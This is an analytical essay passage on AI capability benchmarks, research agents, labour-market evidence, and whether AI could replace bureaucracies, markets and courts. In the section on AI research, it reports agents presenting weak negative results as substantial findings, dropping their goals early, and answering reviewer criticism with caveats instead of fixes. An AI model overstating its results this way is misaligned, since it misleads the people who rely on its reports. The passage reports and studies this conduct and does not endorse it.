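METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement.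 When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because of how developers train them. Rewarding a model for success works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder for something like choosing a research direction.

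METR gives three reasons why even a reliable horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could automate every job. The human times come from people new to the project, and an experienced employee would get more done in eight hours. Horizons probably vary greatly between fields. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no algorithm can score.

### Tests on paid work

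The test described in Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* comes closer to ordinary work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

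When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, which co-created the test, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. The ranking of 10 November, reproduced in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, had Claude Fable 5.2 first with 41.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 21.3 per cent.

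Some of the earlier rise came from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work. It also raised Fable 5's spending limit from 50 to 150 dollars per project. If Fable 5 had spent the full 150 dollars on every project, each acceptable one would have cost about 950 dollars, compared with an average fee of about 600 for the human professional. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to about 360 dollars per acceptable project. These figures are upper limits, since many projects cost less than the cap, but they exclude the client's time checking which deliveries were acceptable. Much of this work therefore seems to be moving from replaceable to redundant, though a client who needs a particular project done still cannot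 rely on AI to complete it acceptably.

The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. At that pace the score would reach 100 per cent in about four months, so the doubling must stop soon. The test leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months. Models do best at audio, images, reports and organising data. They still have trouble when many files must be consistent with one another, as with a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

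The results were also difficult to judge. One brief asked for a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator with a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice the mismatch. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, while human judges had put it at 6.25 per cent. The AI judge and the AI workers were bad at operating the same software, which is the kind of shared blind spot that Catalini and colleagues worry about.

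The projects also cast doubt on time horizons as a general measure of AI ability. On this test, models are no less likely to succeed at projects that take a human longer. They failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but completed in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore reveal little about how well models do design or music.

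Another test, OpenAI's GDPval, gave much more favourable results at an earlier date. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9 per cent against industry professionals in December 2025. OpenAI's flagship model that month, GPT-5.2, completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Later GDPval results are less helpful here because many of them compare models only with one another. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a lead of nearly 150 rating points over GPT-5.2. That implies Opus 4.6 would beat GPT-5.2 about 70 per cent of the time, but it doesn't show how either would do against a person.

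Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models to become more useful as they improve on both tests. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not imply that AI could take over an entire digital profession. In a job, somebody has to work out what the task is, and often notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on work its own staff do, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

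AI is further behind in physical work, though it is improving quickly. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent and its predecessor 27.6, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Because the test was simulated, it is weak evidence about work in real kitchens and on building sites, which AGI in the sense used here must also be able to do.

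### Can AI do AI research?

Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will soon do AI research, and so speed up its own development. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of model use, further computing for experiments and full internet access, but it could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

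The agents did all of the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

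Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's setup probably did not cause them. Newer models might still do better. Fable 5.2 came out only months later and completed more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5.

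An agent that cannot choose a good experiment can still save a researcher a lot of time. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster using one of two randomly assigned models. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares one AI model with another on a single task whose goal the experimenters had chosen. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from the same month suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. These claims are compatible with the two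 rejections if people still decide what to investigate.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they mean different things by it. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about when AI would outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The premise that AGI is close is therefore a respectable forecast, but people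 who know the evidence well reject it, and no test described here can settle the matter.

### More code, but how much more software?

Programming is the best place to look for effects on output, because AI is good at it and programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year. He chose to measure this in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

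| | Before or early in the rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Monthly spending per developer on the main AI tool | $42 | $856 |

The number of pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but some of that might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues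 think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came over the following months.

The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't establish what the additional code was worth to customers. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on its staff's use of AI. Even there, developers' output rose by only a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older parts of the codebase, compared with 44 per cent in newer parts.

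Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment, and the share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but not against problems that take years to appear.

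In results that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Counting lines of code would therefore overstate AI's effect on the software that people release and use. Somebody still has to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and persuade people to use the result.

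### Employment

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for effects of AI on jobs using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

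The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest. The widely reported 19 per cent gap is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110, so it reflects both the fall in exposed jobs and the growth in other occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more people.

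The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace the written-down knowledge that graduates bring from their education, while making what older colleagues have learned from experience more valuable.

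Interest rates and remote work are other possible causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and if firms find it hard to train beginners remotely, they would hire fewer of them with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for remote work and for exposure to rising interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. Neither would lead us to expect the decline to be worst where people use AI to automate tasks.

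Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap between exposed and other occupations shrinks when they account for how much schooling an occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI was affecting graduate jobs, or that graduate jobs are the ones AI affects. The gap had also begun to open before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022". ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so any effects that began much earlier must have had another cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The gap in their sample is real, and AI plausibly explains part of it, but nobody yet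 knows how much.

Freelancers should feel the effects sooner than employees, since a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 per cent in the work most exposed to AI. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became somewhat weaker predictors of who would be hired, while their asking price became a stronger one. At the time, the best AI agents could complete only about 4 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index on their own, so clients seem to give less weight to expertise even before AI can do the whole job.

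Some of the lost demand may have moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, though both companies stand to benefit from that finding.

Slow adoption by employers could also explain why the effects on total employment are so small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that about 53 per cent of people were using generative AI within three years of its arrival on the mass market. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. On the same question in the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok gave in August 2026. People who use AI themselves may work for firms that do not.

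### Why a job outlasts its tasks

Suppose ten people in an accounts office each spend half their time entering data. If AI takes over the data entry and the office has no more work than before, five people are enough. If lower prices bring in twice as many clients, all ten stay. A small firm with a single bookkeeper can't easily cut his job to half-time, so he will probably spend the time saved on something else. The effect on employment therefore depends on how much more of the service people want when it becomes cheaper, which a test of the AI's abilities doesn't measure.

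At the software company in He and colleagues' study, AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests by April 2026. Yet the number of pull requests had grown faster in total than per developer, which implies that about 50 per cent more people were submitting them. The company evidently still had work for developers, although some of the additional people were probably managers who had written little code before, and a growing company might have hired the others anyway.

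Payroll records from June 2026 are poor evidence of how close AGI is. If Amodei is right that people keep their jobs while AI does 90 per cent of the work, but not once it can cheaply do the rest, employment could hold steady for years and then fall quickly. Steady employment therefore doesn't show that AGI is far away. Nor does the gap among young workers show that it is near, since software much less capable than AGI could have caused it.

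## Whether AI could do the work of bureaucracies and markets

If software could do everything a benefits officer does, a country might still need a benefits office. The office also includes rules about who may claim, records that let one official take over from another, and an applicant's right to have a refusal reviewed. Evidence about tasks and jobs therefore can't settle premise 3, that AI will be able to do what institutions do. People needed bureaucracies and markets partly because individuals can handle very little information, and the serious case for the premise starts from that limit.

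### The case for replacement

Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer, called the limits on human decision-making bounded rationality. People can compare only a few courses of action, remember imperfectly, and have little time for any one decision, so they settle for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. An organisation works around these limits by dividing up a problem that no member could solve alone. For example, one official checks an applicant's identity, another checks her income, and a supervisor sees only the cases that neither can resolve.

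A more capable mind might need less help from bureaucracies and markets. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to public administration in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. By AGI they mean a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work. They expect AGI to cost less than human officials, do better work and handle more cases, so that good government would "essentially demand" widespread automation.

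This conclusion follows easily because the definition of AGI already includes most of it. The example of the US tax service is more persuasive. The service audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, partly because their tax returns are simple enough for a crude, rule-based program to process. As a result, Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of the audits. A system that understood context could overlook trivial discrepancies and process the complicated returns of the rich, which the present program cannot handle.

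Bullock and colleagues describe two designs for an AI-run agency. In one, a single vast system takes over all the work. It runs copies of itself in parallel, shares information among them and reroutes work when that helps. If departments and official channels exist only because no single mind could grasp the whole problem, this system would not need them.

In the other design, many AI agents fill the posts of an ordinary agency. This follows the sociologist Max Weber's ideal bureaucracy, which had clearly defined offices, a hierarchy, written records and trained officials applying rules that anyone could learn. Weber saw that real agencies struggle to stay quick, impartial and predictable as their workload grows and the law becomes more complicated. AI agents would not tire or take a dislike to an applicant, and two of them would probably decide a case the same way more often than two people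 would.

The Weberian design makes officials dispensable but preserves the bureaucracy, because all the rules and roles remain and only their occupants change. Only the single system would remove the institution's structure. Even then, Bullock and colleagues expect civil servants to supervise the AI, judge its results and keep some work that needs a person, such as assessing a welfare applicant face to face.

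They acknowledge the drawbacks. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a large model reached a particular decision. An agency can answer for its AI as it answers for its staff, but nobody can punish the AI. If many agencies rely on the same model, one flaw could produce the same bad decision in all of them. They suggest that the most important danger may be centralisation. A system that people can control will leave the decisions to very few people unless somebody deliberately builds in ways for others to contribute.

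Perfect enforcement could also make tolerable laws oppressive. In 2022, the US road safety regulator announced a recall of Tesla's driving software because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same. The law requires a full stop partly so that police officers can use discretion in doubtful cases, and few drivers would accept a penalty for every rolling stop.

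Good decisions also achieve little unless an agency acts on them. Bullock and colleagues mention a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department had no clear procedure for handling the model's warnings, so it followed up late and inconsistently, and a more accurate model would not have fixed this.

### Orders without loss

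Another version of the case concerns obedience. Dean Ball, who soon afterwards became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *Where We Are Headed* (2025) that a chief executive's order loses some of its meaning at each layer of management. One manager misunderstands it, another carries it out half-heartedly, and a third follows it to the letter in a way that makes it fail. If each of five layers kept 90 per cent of the intention that reached it, only 59 per cent would reach the bottom.

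Ball expects AI agents to remove this problem in many business processes and reduce it in many others. When a leader gives an order, he expects perhaps millions of agents to follow it without question. He adds that the same technology could help a US president who believes in the "unitary executive", the theory that the president should have complete control of the executive branch.

He thinks this will almost certainly make organisations more efficient and profitable, but also more top-heavy and perhaps far more variable, so he does not promise that it will make them better. That seems right, since obedient agents would carry out a foolish order as faithfully as a wise one. He also warns that an agent with 99 per cent reliability is still far from perfect. If it gets each step of a 50-step task right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct itself, it will finish without a mistake only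 about 61 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than the five layers of managers.

Farrell and Shalizi, whose paper *AI as Social Technology* is the fullest reply to these ideas, object that carrying out orders from the top is only part of what a bureaucracy does. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell contrasts the thinking behind DOGE with that of reformers who want officials to have more freedom to do what is obviously right, get help from other departments and respond quickly to the public. He suspects that the disagreement resembles an older one between Soviet cybernetics, which aimed to plan everything, and the work of the management theorist Stafford Beer. AI agents that obey perfectly would please a president who thinks officials are sabotaging him, but they would be much less useful to reformers who want officials to notice when an order makes no sense locally.

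Bureaucracies also have to pass information upwards. Farrell and Shalizi describe how China's leaders, unable to see what local officials were doing, began to judge them by statistics such as economic growth, which the officials then manipulated. If the leaders asked a language model for reports instead, the same officials would have reason to manipulate the documents it reads. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. More obedient officials would not have prevented the famine, because they would only have collected the grain faster.

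### What summaries leave out

Farrell and Shalizi also start from Simon, but they give more weight to the complexity of the world that limited minds face. They call the prices and official categories that large societies rely on "coarse-grainings", simplified representations that keep some features of reality and discard the rest. A language model is also a coarse-graining, because it compresses an enormous amount of text into statistical patterns. An agency that replaced its categories with a model would therefore still miss some features of reality, though different ones.

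People can profit from what a summary leaves out. In 19th-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. If a grade allowed up to 3 per cent dirt, a farmer whose wheat had only 1 per cent would still receive the ordinary price for that grade. The owner of the grain elevator could then mix in dirtier wheat until the blend only just qualified, and keep the profit. Farmers felt that the owners were robbing them but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect complaints about AI to be even harder to put into words, since nobody may be able to say what a model has left out.

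They accept that AI could reduce some of these losses. Large organisations are often unaware of information they already hold, because one useful fact is in a filing cabinet in Nebraska and another is in a database in Florida. Language models are very good at bringing such material together once somebody has made it machine-readable. They could also translate between the branches of the US armed forces, whose terms differ so much that the Department of Defense runs a programme to reconcile them. But some of the terms differ because the branches operate differently, and a smooth translation could hide this until a joint operation went wrong.

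### Goals with no common measure

A bureaucracy often has several goals and no agreed way to trade one off against another. Farrell and Shalizi take two examples from a textbook by Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to give the unemployed immediate help and also stimulate the wider economy. The project that hired the most people right away did not necessarily do the most for the recovery. The War Production Board later had to balance military and civilian needs. Officials at every level repeatedly faced such conflicts as they worked out what their instructions meant in practice.

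Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". An optimising program can discard every option that is worse than another in all respects. It can choose among the rest only if somebody specifies how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, 7,000 of them from people entitled to the money. It can decide each case from the submitted papers alone or spend time gathering more evidence. The figures below are invented and assume that AI is much better than the staff at both.

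| Procedure | Days until a decision | Entitled people wrongly refused per month |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, papers only | 10 | 560 |
| Staff, more evidence | 40 | 140 |
| AI, papers only | 1 | 105 |
| AI, more evidence | 8 | 14 |

Both AI procedures are faster and more accurate than either staff procedure, so on these two measures the office should clearly use AI. It must still decide which AI procedure to use. Gathering more evidence prevents 91 wrongful refusals but makes 7,000 entitled people wait seven more days each. That is 49,000 extra days of waiting, or about 540 for each refusal avoided. The office should choose speed if it thinks a wrongful refusal is as bad as 300 days of waiting spread among other people, but gather the evidence if it thinks the right figure is 1,000 days.

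The office could decide better if it knew how many refused applicants lose their homes and how many applicants have to borrow while they wait, but it would still have to weigh one harm against the other. The AI could also reduce the conflict by deciding easy cases at once and looking further into doubtful ones, but somebody would have to decide how doubtful a case must be to get a closer look.

Farrell and Shalizi point out that if the benefits office asked the AI to strike a sensible balance, there would be no general way to measure whether its answer was a success, and so no reliable way to improve it over repeated attempts. A chess program can learn from its defeats because everyone agrees on what losing means. In the office, the AI would in effect have decided how to weigh waiting against refusal, and applicants might never find out what weights it used.

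### Mutual adjustment and unfamiliar cases

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that instructions from the centre account for only a small, visible part of coordination. Much of the rest happens through mutual adjustment, as people respond to what others around them are doing.

Suppose a flood destroys the papers of several hundred people, who then apply for benefits. Under the rules, missing proof of address counts as a sign of fraud. A clerk notices that the applicants all come from the same few streets. She calls the local school, which still has a list of families, and asks her manager to accept a letter from the head teacher. The manager checks with a lawyer, and a neighbouring benefits office copies the arrangement. By the end of the week the rules of evidence have changed, although nobody at the top ordered it. AI agents that followed their instructions exactly would have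 refused the applicants within a day.

Farrell and Shalizi fear that AI would miss the flood altogether. They rely partly on the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that an official uses a strange case to refine her understanding of a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. The political scientist Daniel Berliner finds a similar weakness in the analysis of public comments on government proposals. Language models are good at grouping thousands of similar comments but poor at finding the one with new information for the agency, which is often the best reason to ask the public.

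The weakness arises because developers train statistical models for good average performance, which makes common cases count most. If one applicant in 1,000 comes from a flooded street, a system that gets all of those cases wrong can still be 99.9 per cent accurate.

Lindblom's argument is a stronger objection to AI that merely obeys than to AI in general, because the parties who adjust need not be human. AI agents free to question an instruction and consult one another might respond to the flood within minutes, and Bullock and colleagues imagine agents from different agencies negotiating a joint budget. But a leader who gives agents that freedom can no longer count on them to carry out an order exactly as given, which was the attraction of Ball's picture.

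### Prices and central planning

Markets coordinate people without anyone giving orders. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that they do so by using knowledge that no central planner could collect. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. A food company that can easily pack its soup in glass stops buying tin cans, while a manufacturer with no good substitute pays the higher price. Neither company needs to know that the mine closed. To allocate the remaining tin well, a planner would have to know how easily each user could do without it, and some of that is practical know-how that the user could not write down.

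Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers, and the economist Zoë Hitzig think that advanced AI weakens this argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains that AI can put knowledge that used to stay in a person's head into a transferable form, and that it can process far more information than any human manager. Both changes make central control more practical. In a workshop presentation of the same work, they add that AI may discover useful patterns that no person knew (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025).

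They develop the idea with a model of who should own a business. Think of a café manager and the headquarters of a chain. Each can make an effort that no contract could fully specify, such as getting to know the customers or improving the supply system. They bargain over the gains afterwards, so what each earns depends partly on what they could do without the other:

reward for extra effort = ½ × (extra joint value) + ½ × (extra value obtainable alone)

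Suppose extra effort by the manager would add 400 dollars to the joint value, and would add 200 dollars to what she could make alone if she owned the café. As owner, she will make the effort if it costs her less than 300 dollars. If headquarters owns the café, she can make nothing alone, so she will make the effort only if it costs her less than 200 dollars. Owning the café gives headquarters no similar incentive, because it cannot run the café without her knowledge. In this model, the manager should therefore own the café.

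If AI can copy a café manager's knowledge, headquarters can own that knowledge as well as the café, and run the café without her. Ownership would strengthen headquarters' incentive to invest effort and weaken hers, so the best owner is the side whose effort matters more. Even where central ownership would be better, headquarters might be able to use the knowledge of only ten managers. If AI raises that limit to 10,000, control of many more cafés can move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The early signs they cite include rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities, but this is weak evidence because concentration can rise for many other reasons.

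In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb reverses the example. He points out that a franchise's headquarters often has the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market the brand and manage suppliers, while a manual already covers many of the local decisions. AI could give the café owner those skills and let her leave the chain. Computers, the internet and mobile phones all became cheap and spread widely, and he sees no specific reason in the chapter to think that AI would spread less. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson do consider whether AI will strengthen people at the edges as much as the centre. They reply that single AI agents do better than complicated groups of them, according to emerging evidence, but this is thin support for a forecast about the whole economy.

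Even if they are right about firms, central planning is a much larger step, and Goldfarb has doubts about it too. A chain of 10,000 cafés still buys milk at a market price and still loses customers to a better café across the street. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices and no competitors to reveal its mistakes. The model compares owners within a market, so it can't show that an economy could do without markets.

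A planner would also need truthful information. If it asked the soup company whether it could manage without tin, the company would have an incentive to say no even if it could. In a market, the company has to pay for the tin it says it needs. A planner with enough AI might discover the truth by watching the factory, but the company would have AI too. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help governments see what people are doing and also to help people hide it, and billions of agents acting for their users might make society harder to understand through volume alone. The planner's capacity would therefore have to keep up with an economy that AI was also making more complicated.

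Central systems might also reduce the knowledge they depend on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add a little to shared knowledge when they work out what to do in their own circumstances. Good recommendations from AI agents give them less reason to make the effort, so each person may gain from the advice while shared knowledge shrinks. This result is theoretical and does not estimate the size of the effect. But Hayek's objection was about more than collecting existing facts, since people learn many facts only because they have a decision to make.

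### Bargaining by AI agents

AI might also make central planners and regulators less necessary by letting people reach agreements that now take too much effort. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because finding suppliers, negotiating and enforcing contracts in a market takes time and money. He also argued that when bargaining takes little time or money and rights are clear, people can often settle problems such as noise or pollution by private agreement. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do the searching, negotiating and enforcing, and so replace some regulations that can now only permit or forbid an activity.

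Suppose a bakery could make 4,000 dollars by running noisy machines at night for a month. Each of 200 nearby households would pay 30 dollars for quiet, or 6,000 dollars altogether. If the bakery has a right to make the noise, the households could pay it 5,000 dollars to stop, and each side would be 1,000 dollars better off. But if negotiating took 20 dollars' worth of each household's time, the talks would cost 4,000 dollars, twice the total gain. If an AI agent could negotiate for each household for ten cents, the cost would fall to 20 dollars and the agreement might go ahead.

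Some obstacles would remain however easy the talks became. Each household could tell its agent to report that the noise was no trouble, in the hope that the others would pay. If 70 of them did so, the remaining 130 would offer at most 3,900 dollars, and the bakery would refuse. Agents could prevent this only if they could find out what avoiding the noise was really worth to each household, and people might not want them to be able to do that.

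Before the agents can bargain, a court, a council or a legislature also has to decide whose rights apply. If the households had a right to quiet, the bakery could not afford to buy it from them. The night would be quiet in either case, but with that right the households would keep their 5,000 dollars. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. If the households were poorer and could offer only 10 dollars each, the bakery would run its machines all night, although they would sleep just as badly.

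Easier bargaining could therefore shrink agencies that exist mainly because people find it too hard to negotiate for themselves. It would do much less to replace bodies that assign rights in the first place or protect people who cannot bargain, such as small children who breathe polluted air. Bullock and colleagues also warn that somebody could use the same tools to direct large numbers of unwitting people towards a harmful end, such as a coup.

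Coase's theory does not predict whether AI would make firms smaller. A company hires an accountant when managing one costs less than finding and supervising an outside firm. Suppose those costs are 20 and 30 dollars an hour, and AI reduces the cost of using an outside firm to 5. If AI reduces the cost of managing an employee to 10, the company will contract the work out. If it reduces that cost to 2, the company will keep the accountant. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to help centralised decision-making more, while Goldfarb thinks it could favour small businesses. His example is Shopify, an online platform whose sellers make their own decisions but share tools for payments and deliveries. Firms could then become smaller while the platforms that connect them grew very large. Whether companies contracted out more work or sold through platforms, people would be using markets more, so cheap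 bargaining by AI agents would not make markets dispensable.

### Today's models or any AI

Farrell and Shalizi claim that no plausible AGI developed from current technology could replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. Some of their objections, though not all, could weaken as models improve.

Their point about unfamiliar cases is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. They say that every statistical model gives up some performance in rare situations to do better in common ones. That may be true of each model, but a much better model could outperform its predecessor in both. It could also outperform the clerk, who learned her job from ordinary cases too and might have refused the flood victims. Bullock and colleagues admit that current models sometimes struggle with novel situations, but expect more general systems to respond better. In late 2026 there was little evidence for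 this, since models were still weakest at work that calls for judgement, though the objection does not show that they must remain so.

Any finite system will discard some information, but reformers only need one that discards less than the current system. A system that reads an applicant's whole letter loses less than a form with 20 boxes, and an agency could reasonably prefer it for that reason. Deliberate manipulation is a more persistent problem, because people will try to mislead any system that decides whether they get money or promotion, and better AI will help them do it.

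No increase in intelligence would remove conflicts between goals. Even with a perfect forecast of the effects of each procedure for handling claims, a benefits office would still have to choose between longer waits and more wrongful refusals. If citizens disagree about that choice, better forecasting alone cannot resolve their disagreement.

Near the end of their paper, Farrell and Shalizi allow that the messy interactions they describe may become irrelevant "when the bots come marching in", though they call this a hope and not a rational forecast. But if AI could do everything that officials can do, it could also handle conflicting goals as officials do now, mostly by negotiating and settling for something tolerable. The objection from conflicting goals is therefore a poor reason to think that officials themselves are irreplaceable. To defend that view, Farrell and Shalizi have to rely on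 their doubts about whether such AI is coming.

The optimists' best answer is to compare AI with existing offices. Human officials have never found a common measure for waiting and wrongful refusal either. They strike a balance, often without stating it, and the balance may differ between officials. An AI system could apply a single published rate for trading one against the other to every applicant and show legislators the effects of changing it, which might make the political choice easier to see. This is a strong case for automating most of the office's daily work, provided that the AI is as good as the optimists expect. But the office would still need rules, records and a way to challenge refusals. Somebody would also have to set the rate, and skill at predicting refusals does not give anyone the right to do that.

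## Whether AI could take over the authority of courts and governments

Courts and governments make decisions that bind even people who disagree with those decisions. Premise 3 holds only if an AI would have the right to do the same, and making good decisions may not be enough to give it that right.

Dean Ball, who expects AI agents to carry out a leader's orders without the usual losses, has suggested that AI might replace the Supreme Court and then the US government. Farrell and Shalizi quote his remarks, which Bronzini-Vender reported in 2026. Ball predicted "AI as governments" rather than AI in government, and described AI as a "giant acid vat" that was dissolving society's mediating institutions.

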